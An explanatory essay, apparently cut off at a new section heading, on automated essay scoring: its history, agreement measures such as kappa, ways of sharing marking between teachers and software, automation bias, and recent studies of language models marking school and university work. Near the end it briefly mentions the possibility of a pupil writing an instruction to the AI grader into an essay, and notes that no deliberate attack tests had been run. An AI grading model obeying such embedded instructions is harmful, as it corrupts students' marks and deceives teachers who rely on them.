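# Automated scoring in large classes: supporting teachers' judgement or replacing it

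## What automated scoring is, and how a teacher and a computer can share the marking

In automated scoring, a computer program marks student work and gives a score and sometimes comments. The work may be a one-sentence answer in a science test or an essay of several pages. Marking multiple-choice answers by machine is older and simpler, since each question has one right answer that the program can look up. Written work has no such answer key, and two competent teachers will often give the same essay different marks, so a program that marks essays has to imitate a judgement that people make inconsistently.

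Automated scoring appeals mainly because it could save teachers time. In *AI can grade a student essay as well as a human*, Baffour (2023) considers an American teacher who sees 125 students in a week. At ten minutes for each two-page assignment, one round of marking takes 1,250 minutes, or nearly 21 hours. Baffour, who directs research at The Learning Agency Lab, which has run competitions to build scoring programs, says this workload is a big reason why teachers set so little writing. Marking time, unlike lecture time, grows with class size, so teachers of large classes have the most to gain from handing over some of the marking and the least time to check the results.

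### From counted commas to written rubrics

Ellis Page taught high school English in the early 1950s and, as Viadero (1995) reported in *Making the Grade*, envied the maths teachers, who had no box of papers to take home at weekends. By the mid-1960s he was running Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes the method. At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, and clerks typed the essays onto punched cards. The program then measured thirty things that a computer of the time could count, including words, commas, apostrophes, prepositions and spelling errors. Page called these measures "proxes", for approximations. He distinguished them from "trins", the intrinsic qualities that teachers care about, such as an apt choice of words, which the program usually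 could not measure. Multiple regression, a statistical procedure, could find the weight for each prox that brought the weighted total as close as possible to the teachers' marks. The program could then use the same weights to mark essays that no teacher had seen.

The totals correlated with the teachers' marks at 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The best single predictors were the variation in word length (0.53) and the average word length (0.51), well ahead of the number of commas (0.34) and the length of the essay (0.32). For a harder test, Page applied the weights from one batch of essays to 138 others and printed the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the computer. These ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and in the heading Page invited readers to guess which judge was the computer. The program achieved these results while largely ignoring word order, so an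 essay with its sentences shuffled would have earned much the same mark.

Page put the project aside and returned to it in the 1990s. This time, Viadero reported, the program's weights came from 1,014 essays written for a teacher-licensing exam, and on 300 further essays its marks correlated at about 0.88 with the average of six human judges. Pools of two or three judges did worse. Then a student at a Connecticut high school got a high score for a grammatical essay arguing that an outdoor recreation club would be too dangerous because of rabid aardvarks. Page advised that, for the time being, at least one person should look at every essay the computer marked.

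ETS, the American company behind many admissions and licensing tests, built its own program, e-rater, in the same decade. *Automated Scoring Using A Hybrid Feature Identification Technique*, by Burstein, Kukich and colleagues, describes how the program kept Page's method of regression on measured features but used 57 features closer to the human markers' scoring guide. Some counted types of clause, some identified cue phrases such as "in conclusion" that signal the steps of an argument, and some compared the essay's vocabulary with that of essays people had already given each score. Every exam question had its own weights, fitted to about 270 human-scored essays. Across 15 questions, the program and a human marker were within one point of each other 89% of the time on a six-point scale, compared with 90% for two human markers. Agreement within one point is a loose standard on that scale,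 because a marker who gave every essay a 4 would meet it whenever the other marker gave a 3, a 4 or a 5.

In the 2010s researchers largely stopped choosing the features by hand and instead trained neural networks, programs that adjust many internal weights in response to examples, directly on marked essays. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, traces that change and the later move to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. These models can take in an essay and write a mark and comments, and they need few marked essays or none. The teacher supplies the task, a rubric (a written list of criteria and the marks each one earns) and perhaps some sample answers, all in ordinary words. As *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) points out, this makes automated scoring available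 to teachers who know nothing about machine learning.

It also removes a safeguard of the older method. Page's weights came from the marks that particular teachers gave particular essays, so somebody had always compared the program with local human judgement before using it. A teacher who pastes a rubric into a chatbot has made no such comparison, and *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement with human markers is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. Uto adds that where plenty of marked essays exist, studies have found that smaller models trained on them still tend to come closer to the human marks.

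### Marks that count and comments for learning

Marks that count towards a result, such as a course grade or a certificate, are called summative assessment. Comments on a draft are formative assessment, meant to help the student write the next version, and do not count towards the result. The same program can often do both, but it may do one much better.

In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe their pilot, in which 19 teachers in Washington state used a language-model platform on their own classes' work. The teachers liked the written comments as a first draft but distrusted the scores. One teacher set an assignment out of 10 points, and the program scored some students out of 20. Others saw it deduct points for things the rubric did not mention. However, of the 13 teachers who returned the survey, 42% judged the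 comments not useful, because they were either vague or wrong.

Feedback programs can also help pupils revise without giving them a mark. *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems* (Wang, Matsumura and colleagues, 2022) describes eRevise, a program for pupils in grades 5 to 7. It scores a first draft on how many pieces of evidence the pupil used and how specific they were, then uses the scores to choose a message for the pupil, such as an instruction to go back to the article for more evidence. Scores on both features rose in the second draft, though the study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. The gains were larger in classes where the teacher talked pupils through the messages, and two-thirds of the teachers said the program should reinforce their role, not replace it.

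How carefully a teacher needs to check the computer's work depends on what it is used for. A poor comment on a draft wastes a few minutes, and the student can argue with it or ignore it, but a wrong exam mark stays on the student's record, and the student may never learn that it was wrong.

### Five ways to divide the work

The computer can mark alone, with its mark standing unless someone challenges it. This replaces the teacher's judgement. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) accepts this only where there is evidence that the scores support their intended use. It also calls for software that detects odd responses, which the ordinary scoring model may miss, and advises having people mark a sample as an ongoing check.

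Alternatively, the computer can attach a suggested mark, and usually comments, to each script before the teacher opens it, and she then approves or edits them. The Washington teachers worked this way. This is decision support, since the teacher decides the mark. Researchers call it an override when she changes or rejects the suggestion.

Large exams have long used two human readers per essay, and a program can replace one of them, marking each essay separately from the human reader. The Graduate Management Admission Test, an entrance exam for business schools, used e-rater in this way, according to *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006). The exam board can average the two marks, or keep the human mark and use the computer's only as a check, bringing in another person when the two differ widely. ETS expects averaging to give more reliable scores, and suggests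 the check where the evidence for the program is less clear.

Under routing, the computer marks every script and people re-mark some of them, often those for which the program's confidence is lowest. The human mark is final for these scripts, and the computer's mark stands for the rest. Within a single test, the computer therefore supports human judgement for some students and replaces it for others. Texas marked its 2024 reading and writing tests this way and sent roughly a quarter of the responses to human scorers (Texas Education Agency, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, 2024).

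The computer has the smallest role when it only raises flags and sets no mark that counts. A flag is an automatic alert that a piece of work or a student needs a person's attention. Page's colleagues proposed flags for crank essays in 1995, and Baffour would use a program to pick out mistakes common to several classes, or students who need extra help. The teacher can choose not to act on a flag, in which case it has no effect.

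### Measuring agreement

Which of these a school can safely use depends partly on how often the computer is wrong, and for essays "wrong" nearly always means "different from a human marker". Agreement is how closely two markers' scores match on the same work. Counting exact matches is the obvious measure, but it treats a miss by one mark like a miss by four, and it gives credit for matches that would happen by luck. Quadratic weighted kappa deals with both. As *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) writes it,

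$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{uv}\,O_{uv}}{\sum w_{uv}\,E_{uv}}, \qquad w_{uv} = \frac{(u-v)^2}{(L-1)^2}$$

Here *O* is the number of scripts that got mark *u* from one marker and mark *v* from the other. *E* is the number expected by chance if each marker gave out the same marks but to scripts at random. *L* is the number of points on the scale. The weight *w* grows with the square of the distance between the marks, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

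Take ten invented essays on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Computer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The observed disagreement is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. (The division by (*L* − 1)², which is 9 here, cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.) For the chance figure, the teacher gave two essays a 4 and the computer gave four essays a 2, so matching the scores at random would produce that pairing 2 × 4 ÷ 10 = 0.8 times on average. Multiplying by the squared difference of 4 gives 3.2. Adding up the same calculation for all sixteen possible pairings gives 17, so kappa is 1 − 6/17, or 0.65. In a class this small, one essay can change kappa a lot. If the computer had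 given essay J a 3 instead of a 2, exact matches would still be seven out of ten and the chance figure would still be 17, but kappa would rise to 1 − 3/17, or 0.82.

*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows a common scheme that labels kappa values of 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" agreement and higher values "almost perfect", but it warns that kappa also depends on the spread of the marks and the design of the scale. Testing companies often look for 0.70 because 0.7 squared is about a half, which means the program accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. They also report a test question on which kappa was 0.86 but a different statistic, which compares the computer's marks with an estimate of each answer's true score, was 0.25 out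 of a possible 1.

Even a perfect program could not reach a kappa of 1, because the human marks contain errors too. Uto defines an essay's true score as the average that a large pool of markers would give it, and calculates that the highest possible kappa is roughly the square root of the reliability of the human marks, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between essays. Uto simulated essays on a scale from 0 to 10 with two raters whose errors had a standard deviation of two points. The raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.68. A program that predicted every true score perfectly would have reached only 0.89 against the raters' average, and a program as error-prone as one of the raters would have reached about 0.75. So a developer's claim that a program agrees with human marks better than humans agree with one another may mean only that the program is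 about as good as one ordinary marker.

### Consistent is not the same as valid

High agreement with human markers also does not show that a program measures writing skill. Attali and Burstein, who built e-rater, point out that a program that looked only at an essay's length could agree with human markers almost as well as they agree with each other. Such a program would be consistent, because it would always give the same essay the same mark. It would not be valid, because its scores would not measure the skill they are meant to measure, and students who found out how it worked could raise their marks by writing more.

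Evidence that automated scores are valid has to come from something other than their match with human marks. Wang and colleagues found a moderate correlation between pupils' eRevise scores and their results on the state reading test. Boys in their sample wrote shorter essays, and leaving word count out of the scoring made the scores fairer between boys and girls but less close to the human marks. I would not count that weaker match against the fairer version, because it may partly reflect the markers' own preference for longer essays.

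### Why a teacher may let a wrong mark through

Every arrangement except fully automated marking relies on a person to notice the computer's mistakes, and there are well-known reasons why that person may miss them.

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgement to shift towards a number they have already seen, whoever supplied it. For example, a teacher who would have given 12 out of 20 might give 14 after seeing a 15. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI support in pathology, defines anchoring as a systematic shift from people's unaided estimates towards the AI's.

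Automation bias is the tendency to scrutinise a computer's output less than the same output from a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The first condition applies to a teacher marking 150 essays in an evening, when every correction takes extra effort.

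Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a computer's advice because it comes from a computer, even when the advice is good. A teacher who accepts a wrong mark of 15 may be anchored by the number or may trust the computer too much, and watching her will not show which. To find out, researchers have to show other teachers the same wrong mark and say it came from a colleague. They did this in an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, reported by PsyPost, a psychology news site.

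### An invented example: 150 scripts

Suppose a teacher has 150 scripts and the computer marks 15 of them (10%) wrongly. All the figures in this example are invented except two that come from Baffour. Marking a script from scratch takes ten minutes and checking a drafted mark takes five, in line with research Baffour mentions in which such tools halved the time. Assume, generously, that the teacher's unaided marks are always right. She "sees" an error when she has the script and the computer's wrong mark in front of her, and "catches" it when the right mark ends up on the script.

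When the computer acts as a second reader, it disagrees with the teacher on 15 scripts, and she spends another five minutes on each before deciding whose mark to keep. Under routing, she gets the 30 scripts the computer marked with the lowest confidence, marks them in full with the computer's mark in view, and finds 10 of its 15 errors among them. In the flag arrangement, she marks everything herself, and the computer's 15 mistakes are false alerts about students.

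| Arrangement | Teacher's hours | Errors left if she catches all | Half | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Computer drafts, teacher confirms | 12.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Computer as second reader | 26.25 | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Routing of 30 scripts | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Flags only | 25, plus time spent on alerts | 0 false alerts acted on | 7.5 | 15 |

(The halves are averages over many such classes.)

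A teacher who checks all 150 drafts but catches no errors spends twelve and a half hours and leaves the same 15 wrong marks as if she had not checked, but now they have her approval. With routing, a teacher who catches every error she sees leaves fewer mistakes after five hours than a teacher who checks all 150 drafts and catches half the errors. This result depends heavily on the confidence scores. Thirty scripts picked at random would contain only three of the errors on average, so even a perfect checker would leave 12 uncorrected.

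The five-minute figure is also doubtful. The teacher saves some time by no longer typing out comments, but the rest of the saving comes from reading less closely, which lets errors through. If a proper check takes the full ten minutes, confirming drafts saves no time.

Using the computer as a second reader seems inefficient here only because the example gives the teacher no mistakes of her own, and catching those is much of a second reader's purpose. Because she settles on a mark before she sees the computer's, she is also unlikely to catch none of its errors, as one column assumes. The table leaves out aversion too. A teacher who distrusts the computer's draft marks and needlessly changes one in ten of the 135 correct ones would add 13 or 14 errors, nearly as many as the computer made.

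## How closely language models' marks match teachers': essays in British universities and schools

In the invented class of 150, the computer marked one script in ten wrongly. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026) found a much higher error rate on British university essays, if a wrong mark means one in a different degree class from the examiner's. For the report, a Cambridge-led team of psychologists and AI researchers had three language models mark 761 psychology essays.

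### 761 psychology essays from three universities

At Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, 125 students volunteered essays they had handed in between 2022 and 2025 for 87 assignments. The team compared marks from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with the official marks, which had already been through each university's moderation.

To improve the models' marking, the team wrote 27 versions of the instructions, varying how much of the rubric they included, whether they described the usual spread of marks, and how the model should reason before giving a mark. It chose the best version for each model using 153 of the essays, then averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The results below include those 153 essays, which probably makes the models look slightly more accurate than they are.

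| University | Essays | Same degree class as the examiner | Average gap in marks (out of 100) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Most British degree classes are ten marks wide (a first starts at 70, an upper second at 60), so two marks five points apart often fall in different classes. Across all 761 essays, the models gave the same class as the examiners about 44% of the time.

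The University of Cambridge news story *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports the researchers' guess that the models' agreement with teachers varied so much between universities because the range of grades did. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where every essay came from an invigilated exam, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where all of them were coursework. When most marks fall in the same grade band, a model that gives every essay a middling mark will often be right. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also highest at Cambridge, so something else must also have differed. OpRaise advises every university to test a model on its own scripts before using it.

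The models were at least consistent when they re-marked 100 essays over five days. Gemini repeated its mark exactly 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. They also agreed with one another much better than with the examiners, with a kappa above 0.74 for every pair of models. A university that uses a second model to check the first will therefore mostly get the same result, including the same mistakes.

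Most of the error came from the models bunching their marks together. Every model gave several marks fewer than the examiner to an essay the examiner had marked at 75, and several more to an essay marked at 50. On average, models and examiners agreed somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. The models' marks were 0.47 to 0.82 times as spread out as the examiners', depending on the model and the university. Some of the 27 prompts warned the models about this bunching, but it persisted even with the best of them.

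### The headline about generous marking

In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) covered a separate paper from the Cambridge-led study, with a result that seems to differ. That paper, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* by Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), tested two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, on 50 first-year bioscience essays. One academic had marked each essay against seven criteria, and the models marked the same criteria under four conditions.

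The marking conditions affected the marks more than the choice of model did. The human marks averaged 66.1. Given only the rubric and the essay, GPT-5.1 Instant averaged 3.6 marks lower. When Kay and colleagues pasted the essays one after another into the same chat, with the same rubric, it averaged 7.3 marks higher. GPT-4o also gave its highest marks in the single chat, which is probably how a busy teacher would use it. In the other two conditions, the models were shown human marks, with or without the marker's comments, and their averages were between about 2 and 5 marks above the human average. Kay and colleagues suspect that the models' marks drift upwards over a long chat, but they did not test for an effect of order.

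The headline holds for the average mark in seven of the eight combinations of model and condition, though in one of the seven the difference was too small to be statistically significant. A bigger problem is that the models' marks rose by only 0.038 for every extra mark the human marker gave. By the paper's estimates, a model would give about 66 to an essay the human put at 50 and about 67 to one the human put at 80, so it would be generous to the weaker essay by 16 marks and harsh to the stronger one by 13. The article's most striking figure, a gap of 40 marks, applies to a single criterion, the essay's organisation. On the overall mark, the models ranged from 24 below the human to 21 above.

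### Harsh marking at Durham

At Durham University, by contrast, the models gave lower marks than the human markers. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on 55 scripts from a physics module. Each script held five short essays on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Five experienced markers gave an average of 66.3 and the models 52.4, so a typical upper second became a lower second. Giving the models the human markers' guidance raised their average by about one mark. The models also differed from each other far more than the models that marked psychology did. On a typical script, Grok's mark was 9.6 away from the human average and Gemini's was 25.1 away.

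The researchers then added five complete example scripts to the prompt, with their marks, from near the bottom of the range to near the top. The models' average rose to 64.0, and the typical error of the five models combined fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2. Two human markers typically differed by 6.8 marks, so on this measure alone the models now look better than people.

The examples showed the models where marks usually fall, so they gave marks in that region, but they were no better at telling a good script from a bad one. Yeadon and colleagues measured whether the models ranked the scripts in the same order as the human markers, on a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. The combined models scored 0.09 without examples and 0.03 with them. To show how marks can look right overall but be in the wrong order, the paper describes five essays worth 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker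 who gives the same five marks in reverse gets the average and spread exactly right but puts the best essay last.

But the human markers could not agree on an order either. The average rank correlation between pairs of markers was 0.054, so they had almost no shared ranking that anyone could have matched.

The models did much better on other work in the same study. On physics questions with a definite answer, every model's rank correlation with the human marks was above 0.6, even without being given a solution. On plots that students and AI systems had produced with code, it was above 0.83. Older AI systems wrote the physics answers, so real students' answers might be harder to mark. For school and textbook questions, giving the models the official solution cut their average error from 13% of the available marks to 8%, but a deliberately wrong solution raised it to 32%. A mistake in a teacher's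 answer key is therefore likely to make the models mark correct answers wrong.

### Do newer models still mark generously?

People have long complained that scoring software marks too generously. In Project Topeka, an earlier American trial, teachers gave 160 essays an average of 7.6 on a scale from 4 to 16, and the software gave them an average of 8.8, a difference of a tenth of the scale's range.

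The newest models in published tests on British school essays date from the first half of 2026. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, which are practice for the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. They gave the models one generic instruction and the lowest available reasoning setting, so the study tests low-cost marking with little work on the prompt.

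In English Language, GPT-5.5 agreed with the examiners at a kappa of 0.75, while the examiners agreed with each other at 0.65. In maths the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 0.86 against 0.84 between examiners, and in the sciences Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.74 against 0.69. On the English essays, GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to neutral in severity, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 26B were the harshest.

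The authors work for Medly AI, and the scripts came from the company's own mock exams. Only 899 of the answers, on eight questions, are in English. The 0.10 lead in English is still hard to attribute to chance, since its uncertainty range is 0.04 to 0.14.

| Study | Models | Average mark compared with the humans' |
|---|---|---|
| Project Topeka | Earlier scoring software | 1.2 higher, on a scale from 4 to 16 |
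| Kay and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant | From 3.6 lower to 7.3 higher out of 100, depending on the prompt |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | About 14 lower out of 100; 2 lower with marked examples |
| OpRaise | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash | Higher for weak essays, lower for strong ones |
| Fox and colleagues | Models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Near neutral to harsh, depending on the model |

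So newer models are not generally too generous. A constant error in either direction is also the easiest to correct. If a teacher marks twenty scripts herself and finds the model six marks too low, she can add six to the rest. Marks bunched too closely together are harder to correct, though she could spread them out if the order were right. If the order is wrong, she has to mark the essays herself, so the rank correlations matter most to her. For the psychology essays, these were 0.65 at Cambridge, 0.50 at Nottingham and 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan.

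### Some of the bunching comes from the human marks

Part of the bunching would appear even if the models were perfect, though both the psychology and the bioscience researchers treat it as a fault in the models. An essay marked at 80 is usually good but also lucky, perhaps because the marker liked the topic. Suppose the average mark is 65 and the reliability of the human marks is 0.5, so that half of the variation in them reflects real differences between essays. Then the essays marked at 80 have an average true score of about 72.5, and those marked at 50 average about 57.5. A program that gave every essay its true score would look harsh on the best work and soft on the worst. Its marks would have 0.71 of the spread of the human marks (the square root of 0.5), which is within the range OpRaise measured.

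How much of the effect this explains depends on how reliable the official marks were, which nobody measured for the psychology essays. It cannot easily explain the bioscience result. Kay and colleagues chose essays by a single marker's mark, including some from the extremes, which makes the effect larger. But the human marks would have to be almost entirely noise for luck alone to produce a rise of 0.038 per mark. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that their human marks may be unreliable, and suggest comparing models with a consensus of several markers instead.

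### What writing style does to a mark

To see what the models were responding to in the psychology essays, the researchers measured each essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and use of linking words, and checked how well each predicted the marks. All four predicted the models' marks to a small but statistically significant degree, with range of vocabulary the strongest predictor, but they had almost no relation to the examiners' marks.

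A correlation like this leaves open whether better students simply write with a wider vocabulary. An experiment by Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, changed the style and tried to keep the content fixed. They wrote answers to 20 essay questions in standard academic English, then rewrote each one three ways: with grammar mistakes, in slang, and with the phrasing of someone writing in a second language. The prompt told the models in plain terms to ignore grammar, style and informal English. On a scale from 1 to 10, these were the average losses:

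| Rewriting | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same rewriting barely lowered marks in maths and programming. Both models are older, with public weights, so the experiment would be worth repeating on current systems. Some of the loss may also be deserved, because it is hard to turn an argument into slang without weakening it. Still, these models clearly did not ignore style when instructed to.

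Whether rewarding style is an error depends on what the mark is for. In the GCSE creative writing task that Fox and colleagues describe, 16 of the 40 marks are for technical accuracy, including vocabulary and sentence structure, so an examiner who ignored style would be marking wrongly. A psychology lecturer who wants to know whether a student understood an experiment has much less reason to reward long words. Some of the Durham essays came from AI systems. Human markers gave these the same average as the students' work, but the models marked them lower in nearly every condition, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for text like their own would produce.

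Style matters most if it reflects a student's background. The British university samples are too small to show whether models treat groups of students differently. The 761 psychology essays came from only 125 people, whereas ETS tested GPT-4o on 13,121 essays. The education magazine Tes quotes a study by Johnson and Zhang in which a scoring algorithm "appeared to be treating different race/ethnicity groups differently".

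### Teachers choosing between marks without knowing the source

Khan, Liow and Ang (2025), in *Human or AI?*, ruled out algorithm aversion by hiding where the scores came from. At a workshop in Singapore, 33 school teachers looked at ten student posters and, for each one, picked the scores they agreed with most from three unlabelled sets. One set came from teaching assistants, one from a grader built on GPT-4o, and one was the average of the two. The assistants' scores were the most popular for six posters, the GPT-4o grader's for four and the average for none.

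A six-to-four split could easily arise by chance, so the experiment shows no clear preference for human scores. The average's poor result is not very surprising, because it always lies between the other two scores, and a teacher whose own mark would be above or below both will never choose it. ETS recommends averaging because it makes scores more reliable, which doesn't mean teachers will prefer them.

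In a separate task, the teachers scored another ten posters themselves. Their scores for how well a poster showed empathy with a product's users ran from 2 to 4.5 out of 5, while the computer's stayed close to 4. The bunching described earlier also appears here, in work that has little in common with a university essay.

### A language model as the second reader

Fox and colleagues conclude that current models already work as a reliable second marker. Their figures support this for GCSE answers, and marking 1,000 papers costs only $1 to $120, depending on the model. OpRaise is more cautious but includes the same use among its possible scenarios, with the computer marking alongside the examiner and the essay going for review if their marks differ widely.

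If a difference in degree class between the model's mark and the examiner's triggered a review, a person would have to look again at about 49 of the psychology essays from Cambridge, 81 from Nottingham and 296 from Manchester Metropolitan, or 56% of the total. A wider threshold, say fifteen marks, would cut the number. But because the model's marks bunch in the middle, the gaps are largest for the best and worst work, so the system would keep flagging firsts and fails that the examiner had marked correctly and would rarely flag an undeserved 62. An examiner who finds that most alerts are false may soon stop reading them carefully.

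Staff, students and advisers on the project all wanted a person to keep the final decision, and some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. They were less sure about comments. The models wrote three to eight times as much as the examiners, and when the researchers made both sets of comments the same length, people in the focus groups struggled to tell them apart.

### Comparing essays in pairs

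In all the marking described so far, the marker scores one essay at a time. In comparative judgement, a judge looks at two essays and says which is better. Many judges do this for many pairs, and a program uses their choices to place the essays on a scale. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the theory in the 1920s. According to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, people are poor at placing a single thing on a scale, whether it is a colour or an essay, and much better at comparing two.

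The scale comes from a formula for how likely one essay is to win. If essay A has quality *a* and essay B has quality *b*, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{a-b}}{1+e^{a-b}}$$

Equal essays each win half the time, and the further apart they are, the more predictable the result.

In an invented example, judges compare essay A with essay B ten times, and A wins seven. They compare B with essay C ten times, and B wins seven. Nobody compares A with C. For the formula to give A a 0.7 probability of beating B, e^(*a*−*b*) must equal 7/3, so *a* − *b* is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or 0.85. The same calculation puts B 0.85 above C. Only the gaps matter, so B can be set at 0, which puts A at 0.85 and C at −0.85. The gap between A and C is 1.69, and e raised to that gap is about 5.44, so A should beat C with probability 5.44/6.44, or 0.84.

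The scale predicts the result of a comparison that nobody made. This makes the method practical, because a class of 30 essays has 435 possible pairs and the judges need to compare only a fraction of them. In real data the judges' choices never fit together this neatly, so the program estimates the values that make the whole set of choices most likely. The scale also shows how serious a disagreement is. A judge who prefers B to A has made an ordinary choice that goes against the majority, while one who prefers C to A has probably misread something.

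No More Marking, a British company that sells the service described here, has run such assessments for schools for about ten years. It first tried having language models mark essays against a rubric, but they made large errors it could not explain. It then had them compare pairs of essays, and now recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements and teachers 10%. The company first builds a scale from the AI's choices and then checks each teacher's choice against that scale, according to its *Can you find the AI howler?*

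No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* covers an assessment round in which pupils in Years 7 to 9 (ages 11 to 14) at 177 secondary schools wrote about 70,000 pieces. Teachers made 133,983 judgements, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. Human judges typically agree with each other about 85% of the time. Half of the 22,913 disagreements were over pairs of pieces no more than 15 points apart, on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700. Only 324 were over pairs more than 80 points apart.

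The company reviewed the largest disagreements and attributed them to human judges pressing the wrong button or marking down a good piece because of its handwriting. That is plausible, since the AI's typed transcription of one hard-to-read script shows good writing. But the reviewers were selling the system and knew which choices were the AI's. A fairer check would give outside judges the same pairs without telling them who had made each choice.

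The 10% human share also involves less work than the figure suggests. No More Marking's sales page estimates that marking 30 essays takes two hours with a rubric and six minutes with AI judges, and says that teachers still see every essay twice. Seeing 30 essays twice, in pairs, takes 30 comparisons, so teachers would have 12 seconds per comparison to read both essays and choose between them.

### The company's own doubts

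In *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, review the evidence after a year of using AI judges. They think reliability is good but regard validity as unfinished work. The AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do. Scores rise with age along the curve that earlier research would predict. When the company split schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results correlated from one session to the next about equally well in both groups.

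Christodoulou and Wheadon also report that the distribution of scores has narrowed, which they interpret as reduced noise. In the university studies, narrower marks were evidence against the models. Marks can narrow because there is less noise or because the marker fails to recognise exceptional essays, and the spread alone cannot show which has happened.

They say the AI still performs poorly on responses unlike those in its training data, and they have yet to compare its scores with pupils' results in reading or maths tests. They also worry about washback, the effect of a test on teaching. If an AI rewarded long-winded essays, teachers would eventually teach pupils to write them. Christodoulou has tried and failed to think of a way to trick the judges into giving an undeserved top mark, but the company has not yet run the deliberate attacks that engineers use to test facial recognition.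 One reader of the company's blog asked whether a pupil could write an instruction to the AI into the essay itself.

Christodoulou still wants people among the judges, because students should learn to write "in ways that other humans appreciate". Another reader objected to the method itself, arguing that ranking suits an exam that has to separate students, but that a teacher often needs to know whether a pupil has met a standard, and the best essay in a weak set may not have. A scale built from comparisons cannot show whether an essay meets the standard until someone decides where the standard lies on that scale.

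### What agreement with human markers proves

The GCSE and Durham results show how much a model's measured agreement with teachers depends on how consistently the teachers mark. Two GCSE English examiners agree at a kappa of 0.65, so by the square-root rule that Uto sets out, even a perfect marker could agree with a single examiner at only about 0.81. GPT-5.5 reached 0.75, so its marks were probably closer to what a large panel of examiners would give than one examiner's marks usually are, at least on those eight questions.

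The same kind of calculation is not useful for the Durham scripts, where the reliability of one marker was 0.035. Averaging five such markers raises it to about 0.15, so even a marker with perfect judgement would correlate with their average at only about 0.39. With 55 scripts, the highest result that any model achieved, 0.15, is compatible with no skill and also, just about, with perfect skill. Those essays therefore cannot show that the models mark badly, but they do suggest that a student's mark depended heavily on who read the script.

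High agreement may reflect a fault that the model and the examiner share, such as a preference for long essays. Agreement is therefore evidence only that a model can stand in for one more examiner of the same kind, on the same kind of task. The students in the university studies were presumably also writing for a human reader. Students may write differently once they know that a model sets the mark, and the earlier comparison would then no longer apply to them.

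Somebody would then have to repeat the comparison with new scripts and preferably several human markers for each. OpRaise warns that a university that has moved its staff and money away from marking may no longer be able to collect human marks good enough to check the computer against.

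## Public exams where the computer's mark stands: Texas, Massachusetts and England in 2020

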